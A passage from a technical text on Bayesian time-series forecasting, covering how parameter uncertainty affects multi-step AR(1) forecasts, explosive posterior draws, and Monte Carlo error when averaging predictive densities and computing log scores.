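| 4 | 2.06 | 0.99 | 3.05 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 2.64 | 0.40 | 3.04 | 1.96 |
| Very long | 2.85 | 0 | 2.85 | 1.96 |

As the horizon grows, the draws' forecast means first move further apart and then closer together, because all three start from the observed value of 4 and approach the long-run mean of zero at different rates. Four steps ahead, the mean is 0.25 under φ = 0.5 and 2.62 under φ = 0.9. Ten steps ahead, the two means are 0.00 and 1.39.

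The same thing happens with any narrow posterior for a positive φ below 1. A small error $\delta$ in φ shifts the $h$-step mean by about $h\varphi^{h-1}\delta\, y_T$. This shift is largest near $h = -1/\log\varphi$, which is about 3 steps for φ = 0.7, 9 or 10 for φ = 0.9, and 100 for φ = 0.99. For a very persistent series, the disagreement may still be growing at the longest horizon the forecaster cares about.

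The differences in variance between the draws grow with the horizon and persist in the long run. One step ahead, all three draws have variance 1. Ten steps ahead the variances are 1.33, 1.96 and 4.62, and in the long run they are 1.33, 1.96 and 5.26. Their long-run average is well above the plug-in value because $\sigma^2/(1-\varphi^2)$ rises steeply as φ approaches 1, so the draw at 0.9 raises the average far more than the draw at 0.5 lowers it.

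The total variance peaks six steps ahead, at 3.14, and then falls, although no single draw's variance ever falls. It falls because the last observation is so far from the mean. If that observation had been zero, the draws' means would have agreed at every horizon, and the total would have equaled the first column of the table, which only rises.

The tails change more than the variance does. One step ahead, the probability that the series will be above its current value of 4 is 0.16 under the averaged density and 0.12 under the plug-in density. Ten steps ahead, the probabilities are 0.039 and 0.0027, which differ by a factor of 14. Nearly all of the 0.039 comes from the draw with φ = 0.9.

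The expected loss in log score from using the plug-in density also rises, from 0.036 one step ahead to at least 0.066 at two steps, 0.102 at four and 0.095 at ten. The last three figures are the losses if the averaged density were normal, and any other shape with the same mean and variance would make the loss larger.

### When the disagreement doesn't fade

The draws' means converge in this example only because the long-run mean is fixed at zero. If the forecaster must estimate the long-run mean, each draw's forecast settles at a different level, so the means still differ somewhat at every horizon.

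In a random walk with an unknown drift, the spread between the mean forecasts from different posterior draws grows without limit as the horizon $h$ increases. Suppose the forecaster estimates the drift from $T$ past changes, with a flat prior and known shock variance $\sigma^2$. The drift then has posterior variance $\sigma^2/T$ and adds $h^2\sigma^2/T$ to the forecast variance, while future shocks add $h\sigma^2$. The ratio of the drift term to the shock term is $h/T$, so the unknown drift accounts for half the forecast variance when $h = T$.

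Cooley and Parke (1987), in *Likelihood and Other Approaches to Prediction in Dynamic Models*, simulated a related case. They generated 1,000 samples of 100 observations from an AR(1) with coefficient 0.9, then predicted the effect of a policy that added 1 to the constant term in every future period. They set future shocks to zero, so only the coefficient was uncertain. The true effect was 4.10 after 5 periods and 8.78 after 20. Across draws of the coefficient, the standard deviation of the predicted effect rose from 0.38 to 2.75, much faster than the effect itself.

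In another experiment they forecast the series itself from a last observation of 5, using 200 samples. One method plugged in the estimated coefficients. Another drew coefficients from a normal distribution around the estimates and simulated a path for each draw, which is numerically close to using posterior draws under a flat prior. The table shows how often the outcome would fall between each forecast's 10th and 90th percentiles, ideally 80 percent of the time.

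| Steps ahead | Plug-in | With coefficient draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 79% |
| 5 | 71% | 76% |
| 10 | 70% | 77% |
| 15 | 70% | 77% |
| 20 | 71% | 76% |

The gap between the methods opens within five steps and then stays roughly constant, as expected for a stationary series. Neither method reaches 80 percent, partly because the estimated coefficient was too low by 0.038 on average, and drawing values around a low estimate doesn't correct that error.

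### Longer forecasts use more of the posterior's shape

For a given draw, the mean of the AR(1) forecast is $\varphi^h y_T$. The mean of the posterior predictive density is therefore $E[\varphi^h \mid y_{1:T}]\, y_T$. One step ahead, this mean depends only on the posterior mean of φ. Two steps ahead, it also depends on the posterior variance, because $E[\varphi^2] = (E[\varphi])^2 + \text{Var}(\varphi)$. Each further step adds one more moment, and the variance of the predictive density uses moments up to order $2h$.

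In the three-value example, $E[\varphi^{10}]$ is 0.126, whereas $0.7^{10}$ is 0.028. The ten-step forecast mean is therefore 0.50 with averaging and 0.11 without. Because φ = 0.9 accounts for 92 percent of $E[\varphi^{10}]$, the forecast depends mostly on the posterior probability of φ near the top of its range.

Knowing the posterior mean and variance isn't enough either. A second posterior, with probability 0.8 on φ = 0.782 and 0.2 on φ = 0.373, has the same mean and variance as the three-value posterior, and so the same two-step forecast mean of 2.07. But its $E[\varphi^{10}]$ is 0.068, so its ten-step forecast mean is 0.27 instead of 0.50. A normal approximation to the posterior can therefore work well two steps ahead and badly ten steps ahead.

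Economists worked on these moments before they could easily simulate draws. Chow (1973), in *Multiperiod Predictions from Stochastic Difference Equations by Bayesian Methods*, derived the point forecast with the smallest mean squared error. His analytical solution was complete for a single first-order series but extended only five periods ahead for larger systems. Such derivations are unnecessary with posterior draws, because the mean of the draws, each raised to the power $h$, estimates the required moment directly, provided that the moment exists.

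### Runs of coin flips

Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, make the same argument for coin flips. If each flip fails independently with unknown probability $\theta$, the probability that the next $k$ flips all fail is $E[\theta^k]$ under the posterior. In their example, the posterior mean of $\theta$ is 0.1 and the question is whether four components will all fail. If the posterior puts all its probability on 0.1, the answer is $0.1^4 = 0.0001$. If it puts half on 0.01 and half on 0.19, the mean is still 0.1, but the answer is

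$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.01^4 + 0.19^4\right) \approx 0.00065.$$

An engineer who used only the posterior mean would understate the risk by a factor of more than six.

Powers of $\theta$ appear here only because the forecasts cover several flips jointly. The probability that a single flip will fail is $E[\theta] = 0.1$ under either posterior, whether it is the fourth flip from now or the hundredth, so a plug-in forecast at the posterior mean is exactly right for any single flip. In an AR(1), powers of φ appear even in a forecast for a single date, because each step multiplies the effect of today's value by φ.

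Their second example starts from five flips with two successes and a Jeffreys prior on the success probability. The table shows the probability that the next $k$ flips will all be failures.

| $k$ | Plug-in at the posterior mean | Averaged over the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.199 | 0.258 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.186 |

For forecasts of whether the run occurs, plugging in a point estimate instead of averaging over the posterior draws lowers the expected log score by 0.0026 at $k = 2$ and by 0.021 at $k = 4$.

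The gap between the averaged and plug-in forecasts shrinks with more data, but longer runs require more data. Polson and Zantedeschi prove that the absolute gap vanishes if the run length $k$ grows more slowly than the square root of the number of past flips. The absolute gap still vanishes when $k$ reaches that order, because both probabilities go to zero, so their statement that the two forecasts diverge there is true only in relative terms. After 50 failures in 100 flips with a uniform prior, the probability of ten more failures in a row is 0.00146 with averaging and 0.00098 with the plug-in forecast. The absolute difference is tiny, but someone who used the plug-in probability to price insurance against such a run would charge about a third too little.

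### Is the plug-in forecast worse at every true value?

Polson and Zantedeschi also make the much stronger claim that, for joint forecasts of two or more flips, the plug-in forecast has a higher risk than the posterior predictive one at every true $\theta$ between 0 and 1, provided the prior covers that whole range. They define risk as the expected score when the flips come from that $\theta$.

The averaged forecast does not always dominate the plug-in forecast. Suppose there are no data yet, the prior is uniform and the true $\theta$ is ½. The prior mean is also ½, so the plug-in forecast correctly gives each of the four possible results of two flips a probability of ¼. The averaged forecast gives 1/3 to two successes, 1/3 to two failures and 1/6 to each mixed result. Its expected log score is 1.445, against 1.386 for the plug-in (lower is better). No other forecast can beat the plug-in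 at $\theta$ = ½, so no forecast dominates it in this case.

The problem also occurs in forecasts made with data. After one flip, the plug-in forecast is still better at $\theta$ = ½, with an expected log score of 1.504 against 1.517 for the averaged forecast. After two flips, the averaged forecast is better by less than 0.001.

The proof shows that the posterior predictive forecast has the lowest expected score when future flips follow the posterior predictive distribution. Its error is to apply the same inequality to flips that come from a fixed $\theta$. Aitchison's result about averages over $\theta$ still holds. With no data and a uniform prior, the averaged forecast's expected score is better by 0.057 on average over the prior, even though it is worse by 0.059 at $\theta = ½$.

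A normal mean with a flat prior is a special case in which averaging does better at every true value of the mean. A longer horizon gives averaging more to correct, but an advantage on average still need not hold at every true value.

### The IBM forecast

Ravagli and Boshnakov compared forecasts one and two steps ahead on 369 daily closing prices of IBM shares from May 1961 to November 1962. They modelled the daily price changes as a mixture of three autoregressions of orders 4, 1 and 1, with no intercepts. Ravagli (2021) reports in *Mixture Autoregressive Models with Applications to Heteroskedastic Time Series* that the sampler could change the orders as it ran, and that it spent about 25 percent of its time on this combination and 13 percent on the next most frequent one. The forecasts therefore condition on a model that was far from certain.

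They made the forecasts at observation 258, during a volatile stretch of the series. They averaged the draws' exact densities for the price on each of the next two days, on a grid of 1,000 prices from 300 to 450. The two-day density was much flatter than the one-day density. (The dashed lines around their curves are a 90 percent band for the height of the draws' densities.)

The curves from Wong and Li's maximum-likelihood estimates had similar shapes, but Ravagli and Boshnakov wrote that averaging "seems to 'stabilise' the density line", particularly two steps ahead.

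They don't define "stabilise", but it could reasonably mean that the averaged curve depends less on any single estimate. Suppose the three values of φ in the AR(1) example have posterior probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, so that the mode is 0.5. A little more data might change these to 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34, which would move the mode to 0.9. The two-step forecast mean at the mode would then rise from 1.00 to 3.24, while the mean of the averaged density would rise only from 2.06 to 2.08.

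This could well matter for the IBM model, whose coefficients have posteriors with several peaks. Ravagli reports that the EM algorithm converged to different coefficients depending on where it started, and that these roughly matched the peaks. A plug-in forecast would then depend on the starting point. Averaging over all the draws would remove that dependence, as long as the chain samples every peak in the right proportion.

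By the law of total variance, the averaged density's variance is never smaller than the mean of the individual draws' variances, so "stabilise" can't mean that averaging makes the forecast more certain. The averaged density could have a smaller variance than the density at one particular estimate, if that estimate implied an unusually wide forecast. The averaged curve may also look smoother, because peaks at slightly different prices in different draws blur together.

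The figure can't separate any of these effects from the difference between the models. The comparison curve uses estimates that apparently come from a lower-order model, rather than the posterior mode of the model with orders 4, 1 and 1. The lower-order model's orders are 1, 1 and 1 in the article but 1, 1 and 0 in Ravagli's thesis. The three extra lags in the first component could account for some or all of the visible difference.

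Even with matching models, one pair of curves from one date would be weak evidence about stability. A direct test would drop or add a few observations, refit both forecasts and measure how far each curve moves. A test of accuracy needs many dates. *Bayesian inference of sparsity in stable vector autoregressive processes* (2026) has a more suitable design for this. It scores quarterly forecasts 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps ahead over a 40-quarter hold-out period, which gives 40 outcomes at the shortest horizon and 33 at the longest.

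### Explosive draws

An AR(1) with φ above 1 moves away from its mean at an accelerating rate. Such values of φ often have some posterior probability even when the series looks stationary. With 100 observations and an estimate of 0.9, the standard error of φ is about 0.044, so a normal posterior centred on the estimate puts about 1 percent of its probability above 1.

The few draws with φ above 1 hardly matter at short horizons but can dominate the variance at long ones. This happens, for example, when 99 percent of the draws have φ = 0.9 and 1 percent have φ = 1.05, with a last observation of 4 and a shock variance of 1.

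| | $h = 10$ | $h = 50$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance without the explosive draws | 4.62 | 5.26 |
| Variance with them | 5.00 | 38.8 |

At horizon 50, one draw in a hundred multiplies the variance by seven but raises the 95 percent quantile only from 3.79 to 3.99. Similarly, in Cooley and Parke's simulations, occasional coefficient draws above 1 inflated the higher moments, while the percentiles stayed close to those of another method. They concluded that percentiles are a safer summary than moments.

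With a standard prior, the variance can actually be infinite. Liu gives the posterior of the autoregressive coefficients under a normal-gamma or flat prior as a Student t distribution. Let $\nu$ be its degrees of freedom. Far from the centre, the density of φ falls in proportion to $|\varphi|^{-(\nu+1)}$. The forecast variance contains the term

$$y_T^2\, E[\varphi^{2h} \mid y_{1:T}],$$

and far out the integrand of this expectation behaves like $|\varphi|^{2h-\nu-1}$. The integral is finite only if $2h < \nu$. Once $2h$ reaches $\nu$, the forecast variance is infinite. Starting from $y_T = 0$ doesn't help, because extreme values of φ go with large values of the shock variance, and the shock terms then diverge at the same horizon. The forecast mean stops existing later, when $h$ reaches $\nu$.

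For an AR(1) with no constant, a flat prior and 20 observations, $\nu$ is 18. The forecast variance is infinite from 9 steps ahead and the mean doesn't exist from 18 steps ahead. With 100 observations, $\nu$ is 98 and the variance is infinite from 49 steps ahead.

Each draw implies a proper density at any horizon, and so does their average, so quantiles, probabilities and log scores all exist. Software output for the variance can mislead, however, because a program that computes the variance of 10,000 simulated outcomes will always print a finite number, even though the true variance is infinite. That number may look stable from one run to the next, since the values of φ that make the variance infinite are so rare that a run may contain none of them. But it doesn't estimate anything, and it will grow without limit as the number of draws increases.

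### Restricting the model to stationary values

The usual remedy is a prior that gives zero probability to explosive parameter values, so the program discards or rejects them. Ravagli and Boshnakov reject them during sampling by keeping the chain where it is whenever a proposed set of parameters would make the mixture unstable. Heaps (2020) explains in *Enforcing stationarity through the prior in vector autoregressions* that stationarity keeps the forecast variance from growing without bound as the horizon increases, which is often a reasonable requirement for long-term forecasts.

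For an AR(1), the restriction $-1 < \varphi < 1$ makes the forecast variance finite at every horizon, since $\varphi^{2h}$ can't exceed 1. But after averaging, the variance can still grow without limit as the horizon increases. Each draw's variance levels off at $\sigma^2/(1-\varphi^2)$, but the average of these limits is infinite if the posterior density of $\varphi$ stays positive right up to 1. With a uniform prior on $\varphi$, no data, $\sigma = 1$ and a starting value of zero, the forecast variance grows logarithmically, from 2.13 at 10 steps to 3.28 at 100 and 4.44 at 1,000. A prior that falls to zero quickly enough near 1 keeps the variance bounded. So does a likelihood that treats the first observation as a draw from the stationary distribution, because it contains the factor $\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}$.

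The restriction is harder to impose on larger models. With two lags, the stationary values form a triangle, but with more lags or more series the region is complicated and no standard distribution covers it. Rejecting nonstationary proposals is efficient only if most proposals fall inside the region. By a volume formula that Heaps quotes, the stationary region fills half of the smallest box around it for an AR(2) but only 0.7 percent for an AR(4). Heaps rewrites the model in terms of new parameters that can take any real value and always imply a stationary series, so the sampler never has to reject a proposal for being nonstationary.

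A forecaster can also restrict a model's parameters too much. Ravagli and Boshnakov criticise an earlier method by Sampietro for requiring every component of a mixture autoregression to be stationary. This requirement rules out their two-component test model, which is stable even though one component is a random walk.

A more serious problem arises when the series isn't stationary. If it is a random walk with current value 4 and shock variance 1, the correct ten-step forecast is $N(4, 10)$. A restricted model with its posterior concentrated near φ = 0.9 would give roughly $N(1.4, 4.6)$, which is centred too low and much too narrow. Averaging more draws can't fix this, because none of them has φ = 1. An unrestricted prior can cause the opposite error. Cooley and Parke object that a uniform prior over all real values of φ gives explosive behaviour far too much weight, since the range from −1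 to 1 is a negligible part of the real line.

In *Predictive Moments of Simultaneous Econometric Models*, Van Dijk and Kloek (1976) faced a similar choice for systems of economic equations. They noted that priors confined to a bounded region could guarantee that the posterior moments exist, but left open how restrictive this would be. A milder option for the AR(1) is a normal prior on φ that doesn't depend on the shock variance. Its tails fall fast enough to make every moment finite while still allowing values above 1. The variance may still be very large at long horizons, so a forecaster who allows these explosive values should still report quantiles.

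## Simulation error and the alternatives to averaging densities

An averaged density is an estimate, and a second run of the sampler would give a slightly different curve. More draws shrink the difference, but the number needed depends on how the density will be used. A few hundred independent draws may be enough for a plot, but even with 20,000, the log score of an outcome far in the tail can be badly wrong.

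### The standard error at a point

At a fixed value $y$, the averaged density is a mean of $N$ heights, one per draw. Let $s$ be their standard deviation. With independent draws, the standard error of the mean would be $s/\sqrt N$. MCMC draws are correlated and partly repeat one another, so the effective sample size (ESS) takes the place of $N$:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\text{ESS}}}, \qquad \text{ESS} = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1} \rho_k},$$

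where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between heights $k$ draws apart. Statisticians call this the Monte Carlo standard error. It measures the distance from the exact posterior predictive density, which may itself be a poor forecast.

In the AR(1) example with last observation 4 and three equally likely values of $\varphi$, the heights at $y = 3$ are 0.242, 0.391 and 0.333, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Suppose the sampler produces 10,000 draws equivalent to 1,000 independent ones, as happens when the correlation is 0.82 between neighbouring draws and falls geometrically with distance. The standard error of the averaged height is then $0.06/\sqrt{1000} = 0.0019$, or 0.6 percent of the average, 0.322. Treating the draws as independent would give 0.0006, too small by a factor of three.

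Estimating every $\rho_k$ is awkward. *Analyzing MCMC output* (Vats, Robertson and colleagues, 2019) describes a simpler method called batch means. The forecaster cuts the chain into consecutive batches, averages the heights within each, and divides the standard deviation of the batch averages by the square root of the number of batches. If 100 batches of 100 draws had averages with a standard deviation of 0.019, the standard error would again be 0.0019. The batches must be long enough for their averages to be nearly independent.

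The effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated as well as on the chain, as *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) also stresses. Suppose the forecast mean follows a normal AR(1) process across the draws, with correlation 0.82. On the side of the forecast density, the height at $y$ changes roughly linearly with the forecast mean, and 10,000 draws are equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones. At the peak, the height depends on the squared distance between the forecast mean and $y$. The squares have correlation $0.82^2 = 0.67$, so the same draws are equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. The effective sample size that software reports for $\varphi$ is therefore only a rough guide to the precision of the forecast.

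### Why the tails are harder

Now let the forecast mean have a normal posterior with variance $c = 0.43$, as in the three-value example, and keep the shock variance at 1. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, derive the error for this kind of model. For an outcome $k$ forecast standard deviations from the centre, their result is equivalent to

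$$\left(\frac{\text{SE}}{p(y \mid y_{1:T})}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{\text{ESS}}\left[\frac{1+c}{\sqrt{1+2c}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{c\,k^2}{1+2c}\right) - 1\right].$$

The table applies it with an effective sample size of 1,000 at every point. The last column gives the resulting bias in the log score.

| Distance $k$ | Density | Standard error | Relative error | Bias in log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.334 | 0.0023 | 0.7% | 0.00002 |
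| 2 | 0.045 | 0.0018 | 4% | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 0.0037 | 0.0003 | 9% | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.00011 | 0.00002 | 20% | 0.02 |

The absolute error shrinks in the tail, so a plot looks fine there, but the relative error grows because fewer draws matter. At $k = 4$, half of the exact density comes from forecast means more than 2.2 posterior standard deviations above the centre. Only about 14 in 1,000 independent draws lie that far out, so the estimate depends heavily on where those few fall.

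### The log score comes out too high

The averaged density is right on average at every point, but its logarithm is too low on average. If the estimate is half the true density, the log score rises by 0.69. If it is too high by the same amount, one and a half times the true density, the log score falls by only 0.41. For a small relative error $e$ with mean zero and variance $r^2$,

$$-\log \hat p_N(y) \approx -\log p(y \mid y_{1:T}) - e + \frac{e^2}{2},$$

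so the log score is too high by about $r^2/2$ on average.

These biases all have the same sign, so they add up over many forecasts. In *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, Vehtari and Bockting (2026) studied them in cross-validation. This method leaves out some of the data, draws from the posterior given the rest, and averages the density of the left-out part over the draws. They ran up to 37 combinations of model and data 100 times each, with 4,000 draws per fit. In one case with 316 left-out groups, the total log score was too high by about 5, although no single group had a large error.

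Larger errors came from models too narrow for the data. In one case, the total was 78 too high with 4,000 draws and still 69 too high with 16,000. The $r^2/2$ formula also fails in such cases, because the sample lacks the draws that would reveal the large variance. Even with a fitted model for the missing tail, Vehtari and Bockting predicted a bias of only 40. They use the predicted bias as a warning, and trust a total only if its predicted root mean squared error, which combines bias and standard error, is below 1. They advise against subtracting the predicted bias from the total, since it is accurate only when small and adds noise of its own.

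Much of the simulation error in a model's total log score can come from a single quarter. Gustafsson and Villani scored a vector autoregression for US growth, inflation and the federal funds rate on the 200 quarters from 1970 to 2019 to choose how strongly the prior should shrink the coefficients. Five runs with 5,000 draws per quarter gave shrinkage values from 0.30 to 0.80. Much of the variation came from the third quarter of 1980, when the funds rate was far below the forecast. Even with 20,000 draws, the log score for that quarter alone could differ by 4 to 5 between runs, enough to reverse a comparison between two models.

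They avoid the problem with an identity that follows from Bayes' theorem and holds at any parameter value $\theta^*$:

$$p(y_{T+1} \mid y_{1:T}) = p(y_{T+1} \mid \theta^*, y_{1:T})\;\frac{p(\theta^* \mid y_{1:T})}{p(\theta^* \mid y_{1:T+1})}.$$

The outlier's density appears only in the first factor, which needs no simulation. The other two factors are posterior densities, which a program can estimate well if $\theta^*$ is near the centre of both posteriors. In practice, Gustafsson and Villani compute the total score for the test period as the difference between two log marginal likelihoods, one for all the data and one for the training data. With this method, they selected 0.50 in one of five runs and 0.55 in the other four. But for a single ordinary outcome, the method was noisier than averaging because it subtracts two estimates with independent errors.

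Integrating out some parameters exactly also helps. An average of Student t densities, with the shock variance integrated out, represents a heavy tail better than an average of normal densities. A better model helps too. The estimate for 1980 became stable when the vector autoregression had Student t shocks.

In *Understanding the difficulties of posterior predictive estimation*, Agrawal and Domke (2025) report errors of hundreds of log-score units even with a million samples. They trace such failures to test data unlike the training data, many unknown quantities, and a test set that is large relative to the training set. All three conditions can occur when a forecaster scores a long stretch of future values jointly.

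### Estimates from simulated future values

A forecaster can also estimate the forecast distribution from simulated future values, one value $y^{(i)}$ per draw. There are three common ways to do this.

The empirical distribution gives each simulated value probability $1/N$. It needs no formula for the density and works for complicated targets, such as the highest of several series. But it has no density and therefore no log score, and its tail quantiles are noisy. With independent values from a normal distribution, the standard error of the 2.5 percent quantile is 2.7 times that of the mean, so the quantile needs about seven times as many values for equal precision. *bayesics* (2026), a paper on an R package, found a ratio between three and four for the lower end of a 95 percent interval in a small simulated regression.

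A kernel estimate replaces each simulated value with a small bump, usually a normal density with standard deviation $b$, called the bandwidth:

$$\hat f(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} N\big(y;\; y^{(i)}, b^2\big).$$

The kernel estimate looks like the averaged density, but a smoothing rule sets the width of its bumps instead of the model. A common rule sets $b$ to 1.06 times the spread of the values times $N^{-1/5}$, which gives $b = 0.20$ for 10,000 values in the three-value example. At $y = 3$, with draws again equivalent to 1,000 independent ones, the kernel estimate has a standard error of about 0.006, compared with 0.0019 for the averaged density. Smoothing also lowers the kernel estimate's expected height there by 0.004.

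The kernel estimate is worst in the tails. If the highest simulated value is 7 and the outcome is 8, the kernel estimate gives a log score of about 21, while the exact density gives 11.7.

The third method fits a normal density to the mean and variance of the simulated values. This works well when the forecast is nearly normal, as in the three-value example, but if the forecast has another shape, more draws won't correct the error. For the earlier mixture with peaks near −2 and 4, the fitted normal is $N(1, 11.5)$. Its highest point is 0.118, at $y = 1$, where the true density is 0.035.

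### The extra layer of randomness

All three methods add the randomness of the simulated outcomes to that of the parameter draws. For the estimated probability of an outcome no greater than $x$, the two layers separate exactly:

$$\text{Var}\big(\text{share of } y^{(i)} \le x\big) = \text{Var}\big(\hat F_N(x)\big) + \frac{1}{N}\,E\big[F(x \mid \theta)\,(1 - F(x \mid \theta))\big].$$

The variance of the counting estimate comes from both the posterior draws and the simulated shocks, and averaging removes the part due to the shocks. The gain is smaller when the chain is correlated, because correlation inflates only the part due to the draws, which both methods share. The simulated shocks are independent from one draw to the next. For the probability of an outcome above 5, averaging was about 25 times as efficient as counting with independent draws. With 10,000 correlated draws equivalent to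 1,000 independent ones, the standard errors are 0.0011 for averaging and 0.0020 for counting, a ratio of 3.5 in variance.

Krüger and colleagues prove that averaging never has the larger variance of the two methods, whatever the threshold or $N$. Since both methods have the same expectation, the averaged distribution's expected distance from the exact one, as measured by the CRPS, is never larger either. In their 2019 preprint, they wrote that the usual argument did not readily extend to dependent draws, but the version published in 2020 includes a proof that allows for dependence.

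### When the approximations converge

Krüger and colleagues call a method consistent for a scoring rule if, as $N$ grows, its expected score approaches that of the exact posterior predictive density, where the expectation is over outcomes drawn from that exact density. For the log score, this means that the Kullback-Leibler divergence goes to zero, and for the CRPS, that the integrated squared difference between the two distribution functions does. Consistency therefore concerns only the computation, and a consistent method can still forecast badly if the exact density does.

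Their theorems assume a stationary chain whose long-run averages converge to posterior means. The table summarises the conditions under which they prove consistency.

| Method | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged density | Finite forecast mean | Outcomes in a bounded interval, with continuous densities and a positive forecast density |
| Empirical distribution | Finite forecast mean | Not defined |
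| Kernel estimate | Same conditions as for the log score | As for averaging, plus conditions on the kernel, bandwidth and dependence |
| Fitted normal | Only if the exact forecast is normal | Only if the exact forecast is normal |

The bounded-interval condition excludes even an AR(1) with normal shocks, whose outcomes can be any real number. The proof requires the ratio of the averaged density to the exact one to approach 1 everywhere at once, and in an unbounded tail this ratio can approach zero for every $N$. Krüger and colleagues believe weaker conditions would be enough, and point out that programs often truncate the range of outcomes anyway.

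However, some condition on the tails is necessary. The log score of an average of finitely many normal densities grows with $y^2$. If the exact forecast has infinite variance, the expected log score is infinite for every $N$, and the method is inconsistent for the log score. This happens at nine or more steps ahead in the earlier AR(1) with a flat prior and 20 observations. The averaged density still converges at each point and is consistent for the CRPS up to 17 steps ahead, the last horizon at which the forecast mean exists.

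### How the methods compare in practice

Krüger and colleagues also compared the methods in 1,000 simulated chains. They used the design described earlier, in which every draw implies a normal density centred on zero and the exact forecast is a Student t. Because they knew the exact forecast, they could compute each method's divergence from it.

Averaging did much better than the other methods, with divergences close to zero and little variation between chains. With 50 draws, the averaged density had a lower median log-score divergence than a kernel estimate from 20,000 simulated values, and with 150 draws it also had a lower median CRPS divergence. The kernel estimate's log-score divergence varied widely between chains even in large samples, and the fitted normal stopped improving because its shape was wrong.

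Fifty draws would not be enough for every model. In this design the draws differ only in their variance, which has a standard deviation of 45 percent of its mean, and the divergence is an average over outcomes, most of which are not extreme. A forecast would need more draws if the means differed widely between draws, if the chain were more persistent, or if the score were for one extreme outcome. Still, the ranking of the methods was similar at other settings and in a second design, based on a normal model with conventional priors.

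Using real data, they forecast US economic growth one quarter ahead for the 74 quarters from the second quarter of 1996 to the third quarter of 2014. The model was an autoregression with one lag and two volatility regimes. For each quarter, they used only the data available at the time and ran 16 chains, each with 40,000 draws after a burn-in of 10,000. The exact forecast density is unknown here, so they compared average scores and their variation across chains.

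The averaged density's scores varied least across chains under both scoring rules and at every sample size, and tended to be the lowest. The kernel estimate did poorly in small samples, and under the CRPS the simpler empirical distribution beat it. Longer horizons gave similar results. The smaller variation is the stronger evidence for averaging, because variation across chains directly measures simulation error, whereas a lower average score over 74 outcomes could partly be luck.

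The theorems give no rates of convergence, so a forecaster can't use them to choose $N$. They also cover only one variable at a time. Krüger and colleagues expect numerical difficulties when averaging joint densities of many variables, and these can be severe. With 1,000 independent draws and the same ratio of parameter variance to shock variance as above, 0.43, Gustafsson and Villani's formula gives a relative error of 1.8 percent for the density of one series at one standard deviation from the centre. For the joint density of 20 such series at a typical outcome, the error is about 51 percent.

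### Thinning and computing time

Thinning means keeping only every $k$th draw. About one in four of the applied articles that Krüger and colleagues surveyed reported it, with $k$ between 2 and 100. Thinning reduces the correlation between the remaining draws but throws away information, so thinning an existing chain usually makes the estimate less precise.

Thinning the draws may lose little precision when the forecaster averages densities. Keeping every tenth of the 10,000 draws in the example leaves 1,000 draws, equivalent to 763 independent ones, and raises the standard error for the probability of an outcome above 5 from 0.0011 to 0.0013. If the forecaster counts simulated outcomes instead, the standard error rises from 0.0020 to 0.0056, because thinning also discards nine tenths of the independent shocks. Krüger and colleagues found the same pattern when they thinned chains of 50,000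 draws to 5,000. They consider thinning justified only if the forecaster wants a small sample and averages densities.

Thinning can increase precision for a given computing time when each density is expensive. Owen (2015), in *Statistically efficient thinning of a Markov chain sampler*, lets one step of the chain cost 1 unit and one evaluation cost $\kappa$ units. If correlations fall geometrically as $\rho^k$, the efficiency of keeping every $k$th draw, relative to keeping all of them, is

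$$\frac{1+\kappa}{k+\kappa}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1-\rho^k}{1+\rho^k}.$$

| Evaluation cost $\kappa$ | Correlation $\rho$ | Best $k$ | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4 | 1.06 times |
| 1 | 0.9 | 8 | 1.68 times |
| 10 | 0.99 | 83 | 9.29 times |
| 100 | 0.9 | 32 | 13.57 times |

The gain never exceeds $1 + \kappa$, so thinning gains little when densities are quick to evaluate. The exact ten-step forecast of a two-component mixture autoregression is slow to evaluate because it needs 1,024 normal densities at each grid point. On a grid of 200 points, that is about 205,000 evaluations per draw, compared with about 600 for one pass through the likelihood of 300 observations. An approximately optimal $k$ is good enough. Owen passes on a rule of thumb from Hans Anderson, which is to spend about half the computing time advancing the chain and half evaluating densities.

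The amount of computation also depends on the scoring rule. The log score of an averaged density takes one evaluation per draw, but the exact CRPS formula involves every pair of draws. With 40,000 draws, Krüger and colleagues needed about two minutes per forecast to compute the exact formula and less than 1.5 seconds to approximate it by numerical integration. The two results never differed by more than 0.0000007 in 2,368 comparisons.

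### Choosing N

Vats and colleagues suggest running the chain until the effective sample size reaches a target fixed in advance. For one quantity, a 95 percent confidence interval whose full width is 5 percent of the draws' standard deviation requires an effective sample size of about 6,150. This target is a sensible default, but it limits error relative to the spread of the draws' heights, while a forecaster usually cares about error relative to the density itself. In the normal example, 6,150 effective draws give a relative error of 0.3 percent at the centre and 8 percent four standard deviations away from it.

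A more direct method is to start with a pilot run:

1. After discarding the early stretch, keep perhaps 10,000 draws.
2. At each point that matters, such as a threshold, a few grid points or the observed outcome, compute the averaged height, its standard error and their ratio $r$.
3. Choose a tolerance $r^*$ and multiply the number of draws by $(r/r^*)^2$.
4. Repeat the final calculation with a few new random seeds.

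If the pilot run gives a relative error of 9 percent at three standard deviations and the forecaster wants 2 percent, the rule gives about 200,000 draws. The pilot run already has more than enough draws for plotting the central part of the curve.

For a total log score over many forecasts, each with its own MCMC run and relative error $r_t$, the bias is about $\frac{1}{2}\sum r_t^2$ and the standard error about $\sqrt{\sum r_t^2}$. Both should be small compared with the difference in total score between the models. With 200 forecasts and a relative error of 2 percent in each, the bias is 0.04 and the standard error 0.28, small enough to detect a difference of 5 but not one of 0.3.

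The fourth step guards against a pilot run whose error estimate is too small because it missed the important draws. If the runs still give different estimates for an outcome far in the tail, the marginal-likelihood method or a model with heavier tails will probably help more than increasing the number of draws tenfold.

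## Prediction intervals and bands around the density

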